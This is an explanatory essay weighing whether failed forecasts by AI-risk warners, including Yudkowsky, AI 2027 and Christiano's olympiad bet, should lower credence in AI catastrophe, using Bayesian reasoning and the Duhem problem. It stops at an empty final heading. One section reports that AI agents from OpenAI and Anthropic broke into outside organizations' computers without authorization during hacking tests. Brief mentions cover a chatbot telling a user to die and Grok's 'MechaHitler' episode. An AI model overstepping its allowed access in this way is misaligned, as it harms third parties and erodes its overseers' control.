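# Whether failed predictions are a reason to believe less in AI risk

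## What is the argument from failed predictions, and what would it have to show?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the most to develop and spread the idea. They and others who share the worry have also made many narrower predictions, such as how soon or how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and a number of these have failed. The track-record argument is critics' claim that these failures are a reason to believe less in the danger itself.

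The core claim is that advanced AI with goals its makers did not intend could disempower or kill humanity. People who accept this claim can still disagree widely about how likely that outcome is. A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, written as a probability, and a credence in AI catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that anyone knows what a sensible estimate would look like, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, admitting much the same.

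The numbers people give are rough, but they fall into three groups. Many people treat the core claim as a serious risk, with a probability below one half but much too high to ignore. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts human extinction by AI at more than 10% within a decade. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Others think the claim is more likely true than not, and a few are nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky has become more confident over time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reports that he recalls being around 50% confident in the early 2010s and had reached virtually 100% by 2022.

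These figures do not all measure the same thing. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who puts the chance that misaligned AI wrecks ordinary life within a single year at maybe 20%, including through collateral damage such as major wars. Garfinkel's own estimate covers the whole century.

The quarrel over such numbers became very public in autumn 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; Hubinger offered his figure in support, as Prospect recounts. Alexander then challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, called most of the doom scenarios preposterous and said that bets should be over verifiable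 predictions. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered with a list of occasions on which Pinker had doubted that AI would keep improving. In November METR, a research non-profit, reported that progress at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models now help with the research, while OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its timeline forward by five months, as The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) relates. Then on 23 November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out that 2027, the group's most likely year when it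 published the scenario, was about six weeks away. (The killing in the scenario comes later, in mid-2030.)

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the track-record argument goes like this:

1. People who warn that AI could destroy humanity have made specific, checkable predictions.
2. Many of those predictions have failed.
3. The failures were more probable if the core claim is false than if it is true.
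4. The person weighing the core claim has not already allowed for the failures.
5. So that person should lower their credence in the core claim.

A long list of failed predictions proves nothing about AI risk until someone has also defended step 3, which takes real argument on this subject. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, deals with vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that this is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans. People can see a forecast of extinction by a given date fail, but nobody would be left to record that it was right. Most predictions that can be checked are therefore about other things, such as dates and rates of progress, and a critic has to show that mistakes about those bear on whether AI could kill everyone.

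It also matters whose predictions are counted. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), a website, includes a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. It also includes Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that a machine would match an average human's general intelligence in three to eight years. Both men were building AI and expected it to work. Their failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident dates for AI, but neither man was sounding an alarm about it.

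Step 4 is meant to prevent counting the same failures twice. Someone who read through Yudkowsky's failed predictions in 2022 and settled on a credence of 5% has already taken them into account, so reading about them again in a magazine four years later gives that person no new evidence.

### One person, a movement, every technology

Critics make the argument in three versions, and they differ in whose record is supposed to count.

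The narrowest version of the argument is about one leading person, Yudkowsky. Garfinkel collected dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky that he regards as failed or overconfident, starting with an expectation from the 1990s that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and wipe people out by default. He concludes that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Deferring here means moving your credence towards another person's because they hold it, apart from the reasons they give. Garfinkel's own credence in an AI catastrophe this century was in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, which he called "still extremely high". So he is arguing against near-certainty, and still considers the risk serious.

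A broader version of the argument is directed at the whole movement. Casey Mock puts it most sharply in *Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal*, an essay of 2 March 2026, which New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) excerpts at length. The essay responds to a clash between Hegseth's Pentagon and Anthropic. Mock holds that the forecasts of the "doomer community" have been "nearly without exception, wrong", and fundamentally so, because the trajectory they imagine has repeatedly failed to occur. He focuses on a political failure, arguing that people who had spent years worrying about uncontrollable machines did not consider what the people running the US government would do with a technology they had been told was a turning point in history.

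Even if Mock is right about that, it is a failure of political foresight, and whether an AI system can escape its makers' control does not depend on whether anyone anticipated Hegseth. His example can still lower one's opinion of the forecasters' judgement. "Nearly without exception" is a claim about a proportion, so establishing it requires counting the successful predictions too.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, quotes Mock with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He complains that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across intellectual work) within two or three years were wildly off, and that the loudest doomers oversold the technology and so enriched the companies they feared. But he also worries about a boy-who-cried-wolf situation "when true AGI does arrive", and he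 wants society to work much harder on AI safety even if it has ten or twenty years. Six months later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) rejected extinction by that date but granted that many of the risks are real. He judges the forecasting record harshly and objects to short timelines and certainty, yet still thinks that the problem deserves more work.

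The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose made a milder form of the charge at a round table he moderated at the DealBook Summit. He said that safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem, because people discount the warnings as companies keep releasing systems and the world doesn't end. Roose was describing how people react, and whether they are right depends on whether anyone had predicted that those particular systems would end the world.

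Ball (2026) has a different target in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, which opens by claiming that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Ball's examples include a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that all disease would end in about a decade. Counting the industry's failed predictions together mixes promises with warnings, and a broken promise of that kind does not obviously make the warnings less credible.

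The widest version of the argument covers every technology. At the same round table, Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, said that people had at some point thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* reports a milder, related argument from a New York Times essay, which lists AI after climate change and Covid in a series of apocalyptic alarms but concedes that some will prove better founded than others. The people who were wrong about trains are not the people now warning about AI, so the widest version doesn't draw on the judgement of today's forecasters or the content of their theory. It has to rest on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a class of similar cases. If the cases really are similar, it would count against all three strengths of the core claim.

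### How a failure moves a credence

Step 3 has an exact form. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how probable it is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Then:

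new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone with a 20% credence that AI will bring about the catastrophe puts the odds at 1/4. If a prediction then fails, and failure was twice as probable with the claim false as with it true, the likelihood ratio is 1/2. The new odds are 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the credence drops to 1 in 9, or about 11%. If the failure had been equally probable either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the credence would not have changed.

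If the prediction had come true, the credence would have risen by an amount that depends on the separate probabilities of failure. We can assume these were 40% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. The chance of success was then 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, a ratio of 3, so success would have raised the odds from 1/4 to 3/4, a credence of about 43%. Before anyone knew the outcome, the overall chance of success was 28% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2). The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is the 20% we started with (0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%).

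That holds for any numbers. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might end up with, each weighted by its probability. So if success would have raised a credence, failure must lower it. The two changes can differ in size. Here success would have raised the credence by 23 points, while failure lowers it by only 9, because failure was more likely.

The rule applies to everyone in the dispute. Garfinkel concedes that he cherry-picked Yudkowsky's failed predictions and says this would normally be bad, but he thinks it is fair against someone who is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. Anyone who wants credit for successful predictions must accept losing credit for failed ones. Likewise, critics should not treat a prediction's failure as a refutation if they would have given its success no weight.

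The rule does not justify substituting one prediction for another. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues against people who say we should trust the AI industry's forecasts because it has been right about so much. He agrees that those who predicted very fast improvement in AI were correct, but points out that a transformed world is a separate prediction, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. The success of the first prediction supports the second only so far as the two are connected, and the same limit applies to failure.

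### Two routes from a failure to the core claim

A failed prediction can count directly against the core claim if the claim implied it. The best candidate is fast takeoff, a jump from modest to overwhelming AI capability within days to months. Garfinkel says that this was arguably the central premise of the classic arguments for AI risk, which often began by arguing that a sudden jump was likely and based the rest of the case on it. For anyone whose belief rested on those arguments, gradual progress is evidence against the belief, no matter who predicted the jump. Garfinkel allows that there may be very strong arguments that don't depend on fast takeoff. Gradual progress gives people who believe for those reasons much less reason to doubt.

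A failed prediction can also weaken the case for AI risk indirectly, by reducing trust in the people who made it. Yudkowsky's old forecast about nanotechnology implied nothing about whether AI is dangerous. But its failure suggests that his confident views about technological doom can be badly wrong, so someone who believes in AI risk partly because he does should give his present confidence less weight. Someone who worked through the arguments without relying on him need not change their credence.

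A single failed prediction can weaken both an argument and the forecaster's credibility. If Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff fails, the classic arguments lose a premise, and the failure also counts against him as a forecaster. But a critic who cites the failure should say which effect they mean, because each needs different evidence. Criticizing the argument requires showing what the claim implied, while criticizing the forecaster requires showing how much people were relying on him.

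If a critic does show that some failure had a likelihood ratio below 1, the next question is how far anyone should move, and much of the disagreement is about this. Going from 20% to 11% nearly halves the credence, but 11% is still a serious risk and close to the figure for which Hubinger made headlines. Dismissing the core claim, say by going from 20% to 1%, means lowering the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 99, which takes a ratio of about 1/25. No failure can be more than 100% probable if the claim is false, so one failure can have that ratio only if the claim made the prediction at least about 96% certain, leaving at most about a 4% chance of failure. The ratios of several smaller failures can multiply to 1/25, provided the failures are separate mistakes and not one mistake counted several times.

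Few dated forecasts come close to that. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, but its forecasters' medians were somewhat later, as Pinker notes. Someone who accepted the core claim and used their dates would have thought a miss in 2027 at least as probable as a hit. For that person, the miss has a ratio of at least one half by the direct route, so a credence of 20% could fall no lower than 11%.

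## What did people who warn about AI predict, and what happened?

Some well-known predictions by people who warn about AI failed badly, some came true or nearly so, and several are still open. Most were about when AI would reach some level of ability or how people would build it, and hardly any were about AI doing great harm by a certain date.

| Prediction | Who and when | Stated confidence | Outcome | Subject |
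|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology arrives by 2010 and by default kills everyone | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1999 | "My own guess" for the date | Failed | Danger (from nanotechnology), timing |
| His own team's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | "Best guess", no probability | Failed | Timing |
| A small team with little computing power writes an AI that improves itself and soon takes over the world | Yudkowsky, 2008 | His median scenario, no probability | Contradicted so far | How AI is built, danger |
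| AI algorithms improve by about 30% a year | Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines, 2020 | The estimate she was least sure of | About 200% a year | Timing |
| An AI can win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least 16% | Gold-level result, July 2025 | Timing |
| The same | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher, 2021 | 8% | The same | Timing |
| Smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years | Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | A range, no probability | Open until 2043 | Timing |
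| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher, 2024 | "Strikingly plausible" | Open | Timing |
| Some fifteen measures of AI progress in 2025 | AI Futures Project, 2025 | Single figures in a scenario | About 65% of the predicted pace | Timing |

Only the first row puts a date on a catastrophe, and that catastrophe was supposed to come from a different technology.

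### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Yudkowsky made his nanotechnology prediction in a 1999 essay. He thought someone would almost certainly use the technology as a weapon, and he hoped superhuman AI would come first. As Garfinkel understands it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, this worry was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first set out to build superhuman AI itself, because its founders saw no other way to manage nanotechnology in time.

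The 2001 prediction came out of that work. Yudkowsky thought his team's AI would reach "transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, though in the same passage he called the date only a guess that depended heavily on funding. The institute planned its own programming language, Flare, and Yudkowsky developed a theory of intelligence that he thought might let a handful of brilliant people build such an AI. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on any of it, but he says he only skimmed some of these documents.

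Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first of these predictions, and he tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His defenders compare quoting it to digging up somebody's school essays. That is a fair reason to give the predictions less weight, but not to ignore them. They resemble his present view quite closely, because in both cases he was far more confident than other informed people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The failures are therefore mostly a reason not to be nearly certain of the core claim.

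Yudkowsky has also partly acknowledged the mistake. In a later dialogue he mocked "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected AI's breakthrough in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. The dates for the war differ, although both come from 1999. Garfinkel had looked for an account of what Yudkowsky learned from the nanotechnology mistake and how he applied it to his AI forecasts, but hadn't found one.

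The 2008 prediction is harder to score. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a team of programmers who find some deep new insights and, in a basement, write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on how big the jump would be, he suggested that world output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) in not much more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data.

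AI companies have since got their results with enormous amounts of both, so Hanson was closer on that point. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that a few dozen lines of code can describe the designs behind today's systems, and that one general design now dominates many fields, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Garfinkel concedes that Hanson's judgement doesn't look good either, since he thought favourably of Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky's prediction is best judged in parts. He did well on the simplicity of the design and badly on the computing power. The sudden jump has not happened, but nobody can yet rule it out. Garfinkel lists this example as "somewhat disputable" and says only that the prediction looks very likely to fail.

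### The olympiad bet

The bet on the mathematics olympiad is a cleaner test, because both sides wrote down a probability. Yudkowsky and Christiano both worry about AI, but they disagree about how abruptly it will improve. In November 2021, they each estimated the chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, between 2022 and 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, also lists Christiano's 4% estimate for an AI solving the hardest problem.

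On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. According to Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose.

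Whether this settles the bet depends on its wording. The bet was based on an official challenge that required the AI's makers to release it publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky called that requirement a foolish obstacle, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that he stood by a probability of more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". In a comment on Manifold, Christiano preferred to ask whether an AI built before the olympiad could win gold. One reader of the post thought OpenAI's result fell just short of the agreed standard but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's version.

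Christiano had said beforehand how much the result should count. If two forecasters start with equal weight, their relative weight afterwards is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the gold left Yudkowsky with twice Christiano's weight. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano later moved these weights to a footnote, because neither man had thought hard about the olympiad and it would be reasonable to change one's mind less.

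Yudkowsky's forecast looks good mainly in comparison with Christiano's, since both men underestimated AI but Yudkowsky did so by less. If we take his 16% at face value, he too thought a gold was unlikely. By the same rule, someone who had said 50% would deserve about three times as much weight as Yudkowsky (50/16). The market stood at 58% early on, before one trader bet it down to 40%.

Christiano had also written that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That estimate concerns when very powerful AI will arrive and doesn't address whether it would be dangerous. He and Yudkowsky also looked for a test more favourable to Yudkowsky, based on a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not. Christiano reports that they found no clear-cut one that would be settled in time.

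### AI 2027 and other forecasts of progress

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a speed, where 1 means that progress matched the predicted pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Measured by category, progress ran at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, which the group summarizes as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The group distrusts these higher figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which gives that topic too much weight.

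The scenario's predictions had mixed results. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now estimates the lead at two months at most.

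The group also marked itself down on how much AI speeds up AI research. It had overestimated the speed-up that already existed in early 2025, before METR ran a trial in which AI tools made software developers slower. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this error in the starting point arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. Other readers thought some of the grades were too generous. One pointed out that in the scenario, companies update their models "frequently", with no indication of how often.

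At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 once the group allows for slower growth in computing power and staff. The error so far is therefore a year or two. That is a reason to distrust the scenario's dates, but a prediction of no AI progress in 2025 would have been much further off. The group's timelines grew longer during 2025 and then, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), slightly shorter by mid-2026.

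These grades have very little to do with danger. One reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the group can grade capability strictly, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes properly wrong. The scenario's one prediction about bad behaviour was that, by late 2025, ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. The group lists the "MechaHitler" episode, in which the chatbot Grok took up that name, as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted it.

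Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had an earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the coming years that he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone reading it without checking the date might take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. The praise is generous, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked with Kokotajlo on the new scenario.

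*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction marked wrong was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best free models were three to six months behind the companies' best. One reader objected that this is still a long way behind, and the grader accepted that the verdict depends on reading the claim broadly, as a prediction that the companies' lead would last.

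People who warn about AI have also erred by expecting too little. Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive was close on spending and the price of computing but wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. Alexander's later review concludes that this error threw off the whole estimate. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, thinks that the forecasts Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 for the year ahead were very accurate. Their main error was to greatly underestimate AI companies' revenue. If worried people simply exaggerated everything about AI, they would not have made errors in both directions.

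### Agents that overstepped in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the computers of real outside organizations during tests of hacking ability. Nobody had authorized these attacks.

People who warn about AI have argued for years that a capable system will get round restrictions that block its goal. On that view, these incidents are an early, small case of what they fear. Sceptics can answer that the companies had trained these systems to hack and then asked them to hack, so a poorly contained test explains most of what happened. They can add that engineers stopped the agents and nobody died. Some sceptics go further and argue that the people who warn got a prediction wrong, because ordinary chatbots behave well and human values proved easy to teach.

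The evidence is also disputed. The blog essay *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem* criticises AI companies for announcing alarming behaviour while controlling the data, timing and interpretation, which leaves outsiders with a warning but no neutral test of it.

The incidents support the idea that capable agents can overstep without anyone wanting them to, which is one step in the argument for the core claim. They are therefore some reason to treat AI as a serious risk. But they provide little evidence about whether a system could hold out against determined people for long, and the stronger versions of the core claim require that it could. The incidents also count for less in a track record than the olympiad bet, because a general warning that agents will overstep has no date or probability, and some incident was always likely to fit it eventually.

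### An open call for refuted predictions of catastrophe

Around the end of 2024, a writer who takes AI risk seriously looked for the false alarms that critics kept mentioning. None of the five published accusations of crying wolf that the writer started with cited an actual prediction. Some cited calls for regulation instead, but a person who wants rules for models above a certain size may think there is only a small chance of disaster. A year without a disaster wouldn't prove that person wrong, just as a year without a fire doesn't prove a homeowner wrong to guard against one.

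The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Four kinds of answer came back:

- The Future Society, a non-profit, had proposed strict rules in 2023 for models trained with at least 10^23 calculations, a level that existing and harmless models had already passed. The writer thought the threshold was a mistake, but it was a proposal and not a forecast.
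- StopAI, a protest group, had supposedly claimed that every model above the same size risked causing extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't verify this, found it believable and called it the plainest case of crying wolf.
- Yudkowsky has said that AI could improve itself and overpower humanity at almost any point, but he refuses to name years, so no date of his has passed.
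- OpenAI held back its early language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. The company's worry at the time was misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction.

No entry met the writer's standard, but the method was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the post, many of them already shared the writer's views, and the writer set the standard and judged the entries. A short search elsewhere finds at least two candidates. One is Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction, which the post excluded by asking only about AI. The other, listed in the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, is by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

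"Very few" is therefore a safer conclusion than "none". The call still weakens Kevin Roose's charge of crying wolf, because the only possible example it turned up was a fringe group that may have predicted that a particular system would end the world. The writer also said it will be fair to say that the community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at most.

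### How lists of failures mislead

Suppose someone makes 40 predictions, gives each a 70% chance, and 28 come true, which is the number those probabilities implied. A critic could still make the forecaster look bad by publishing a list of the other 12. A list of failures leaves out how many predictions the person made, so readers can't tell a bad forecaster from a good one who makes a lot of predictions.

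Garfinkel admits to cherry-picking and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a more positive impression of Yudkowsky. He also saw a roughly 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the essay. He calls only the first two of his six examples, nanotechnology and the AI due by 2010, "fairly clearcut". One of the other four is Yudkowsky's reliance on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about consistent choice to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel thinks the criticism of those arguments is strong but doesn't know how many researchers agree with him. That dispute is about reasoning, and no event has shown either side to be wrong.

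The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has a different problem because it excludes predictions that came true. In mid-2026 it held 37 records, all either refuted or still open. Patrick Grady started the archive, according to The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, and its preface states that its purpose is neither ridicule nor vindication.

Few of the entries are warnings. Nearly all of the nineteen earliest, dated 1958 to 2018, are about when machines would reach some ability or take over some kind of work. Many come from people who were looking forward to it, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investors Vinod Khosla and Masayoshi Son. Two of the nineteen are Yudkowsky's, and one is Nick Bostrom's, which remains open until 2033. Only Vinge's is about the end of the human era.

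Some of the verdicts are doubtful too. Yudkowsky's first entry is a 1996 passage on how an AI's speed might double faster and faster once it matched a human. The Archive gives it a deadline of 2021, but the quoted words contain no calendar date, only intervals that start when AI reaches human level. Hinton's entry is his 2016 claim that AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. Grady's evidence against it is that the number of American radiologists has grown and that they use AI as an aid. That refutes Hinton's accompanying advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than they do, because a hospital can need more radiologists either way.

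### What a fair score needs

A fair score would start from all of a person's predictions, or from a sample not chosen for its results. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he could not pick people whose records suited him. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018, some running to 2050. To hold himself to them, he promised in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) to review them every year, and he left the original post unedited, typos included.

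The predictions also need probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This unusually complete record shows that regular forecasters of AI miss about a third of the time even when they look only a year ahead. But a 48% hit rate is poor if the forecasters were 90% sure of each prediction and impressive if they thought each one unlikely. Without stated probabilities, readers can't check calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people give match how often the predicted things happen. Yudkowsky's refusal to name years doesn't count in his favor here, because it protects him from failures like that of 2010 but also keeps him from claiming much when AI moves fast.

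Scoring a whole movement's predictions requires deciding whose count, which is difficult. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), sceptics replying to their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, observe that no single text unites the AI safety community. A critic can therefore score the community on StopAI's predictions, while a defender can use Christiano's. The least arbitrary choice is to use the predictions of the people whose views persuaded the scorer.

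Sceptics' predictions need checking too. The technology writer Ed Zitron argued that tech companies, including Google and Microsoft, were pushing AI into everything out of desperation to restart growth in a dying business. Luu (2026) checked this claim against the companies' accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Revenue at Google's parent company grew by 9% in 2023, 15% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026, and Microsoft's growth rose from 12% to 18% over the same period. Matthews, as a journalist, dismissed AI risk in 2015 as speculation about a technology that didn't exist, and now says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong. He now works for a charitable funder that has long been concerned with AI risk and that he once profiled as a reporter. Both men misjudged how far AI would go, but neither mistake proves that AI is dangerous. A critic who trusts Yudkowsky's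 warnings less because of what he expected by 2010 should also trust reassurances less from people who expected AI to come to nothing.

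## How much should one failed prediction lower belief in the claim behind it?

Hardly any of the failed predictions in that record followed from the core claim alone. The claim that AI could destroy humanity implies nothing about the year 2010, or about what a small team can build with little computing power. A forecast that anyone can check also requires assumptions about things like how fast AI improves. When the forecast fails, the core claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

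Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who explained it in 1906, as Worrall relates. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) quotes his conclusion that a physicist can only test "a whole group of hypotheses" together. For example, astronomers can't predict a planet's position from Newton's theory of gravity without also assuming which other bodies are pulling on it. So when Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, either Newton's theory was wrong or the list of known planets was incomplete. Astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another planet, but it didn't exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

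The psychologist Gershman (2019) uses the Neptune case to show that blaming an assumption can lead to a discovery, even though psychologists often treat it as a flaw in human reasoning. Logic alone can't settle when blaming an assumption is reasonable. A critic who says that a failed forecast refutes the core claim is taking the supporting assumption for granted, and a defender who blames only the assumption is taking the core claim for granted. Bayes' rule offers a way to divide the blame between the claim and the assumption.

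### A worked example

Suppose a reader has 50% credence in the core claim and 30% in a supporting assumption, and that the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the reader's credence in the other. Together they imply a prediction, so it cannot fail if both are true. Failure has the same probability in each of the other three cases. The table shows how a failed prediction changes the reader's credence in each of the four combinations, and repeats the exercise for a reader who was 90% sure of the assumption.

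| Combination | Assumption at 30%: before | After | Assumption at 90%: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 15% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Core claim true, assumption false | 35% | 41% | 5% | 9% |
| Core claim false, assumption true | 15% | 18% | 45% | 82% |
| Both false | 35% | 41% | 5% | 9% |

The failure eliminates the top row, and the other three keep their proportions because failure was equally probable in each. For the reader who doubted the assumption, the probability of the core claim falls from 50% to 41% and that of the assumption from 30% to 18%. For the reader who was confident of the assumption, the probability of the core claim falls from 50% to 9% and that of the assumption from 90% to 82%.

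There is a short rule behind these numbers. Call the reader's credence in the assumption *a*, and call the chance of failure in the lower three rows *f*. If the core claim is true, the prediction can fail only if the assumption is false, which has a probability of (1 − *a*) × *f*. If the core claim is false, the probability of failure is simply *f*. Dividing the first by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 − *a*

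The ratio is 0.7 with the assumption at 30% and 0.1 with the assumption at 90%. Because *f* cancels out, it doesn't matter whether the failure was likely or unlikely overall. By the same reasoning, the ratio for the assumption is one minus the credence in the core claim, which is 0.5 for both readers.

How far a given ratio moves someone depends on where they started:

| Credence in the core claim before | After, with the assumption at 30% | After, with the assumption at 90% |
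|---|---|---|
| 10% (a serious risk) | 7% | 1% |
| 60% (likely) | 51% | 13% |
| 99% (near-certain) | 98.6% | 91% |

The drop in belief for the person who was nearly certain is larger than it looks. The philosopher Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, points out that large changes look small when percentages are near the top of the scale. Going from 99% to 91% makes the claim about nine times as likely to be false.

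Defenders of a claim often respond to a failed prediction by dropping the assumption. That is legitimate, but it doesn't restore their original credence, because the 41% in the example is already the probability that the core claim is true and the assumption false. Getting back to 50% requires separate evidence that the assumption was false, while separate evidence that it was true would reduce credence in the core claim to zero.

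The example also lowers belief more than most real cases would, because it treats the prediction as certain to succeed if the core claim and the assumption are both true. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in AI's abilities at some point, but he names no year, so slow progress up to now is quite compatible with his view. Suppose there were still a 50% chance of seeing what people have seen so far if the core claim and the assumption were both true. The ratio would then be 0.85 for the reader who held the assumption at 30%, and 0.55 for the reader who held it at 90%. The first reader's belief in the core claim would fall from 50% to 46%, and the second reader's from 50% to 35%.

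### The moon, and what rival views predicted

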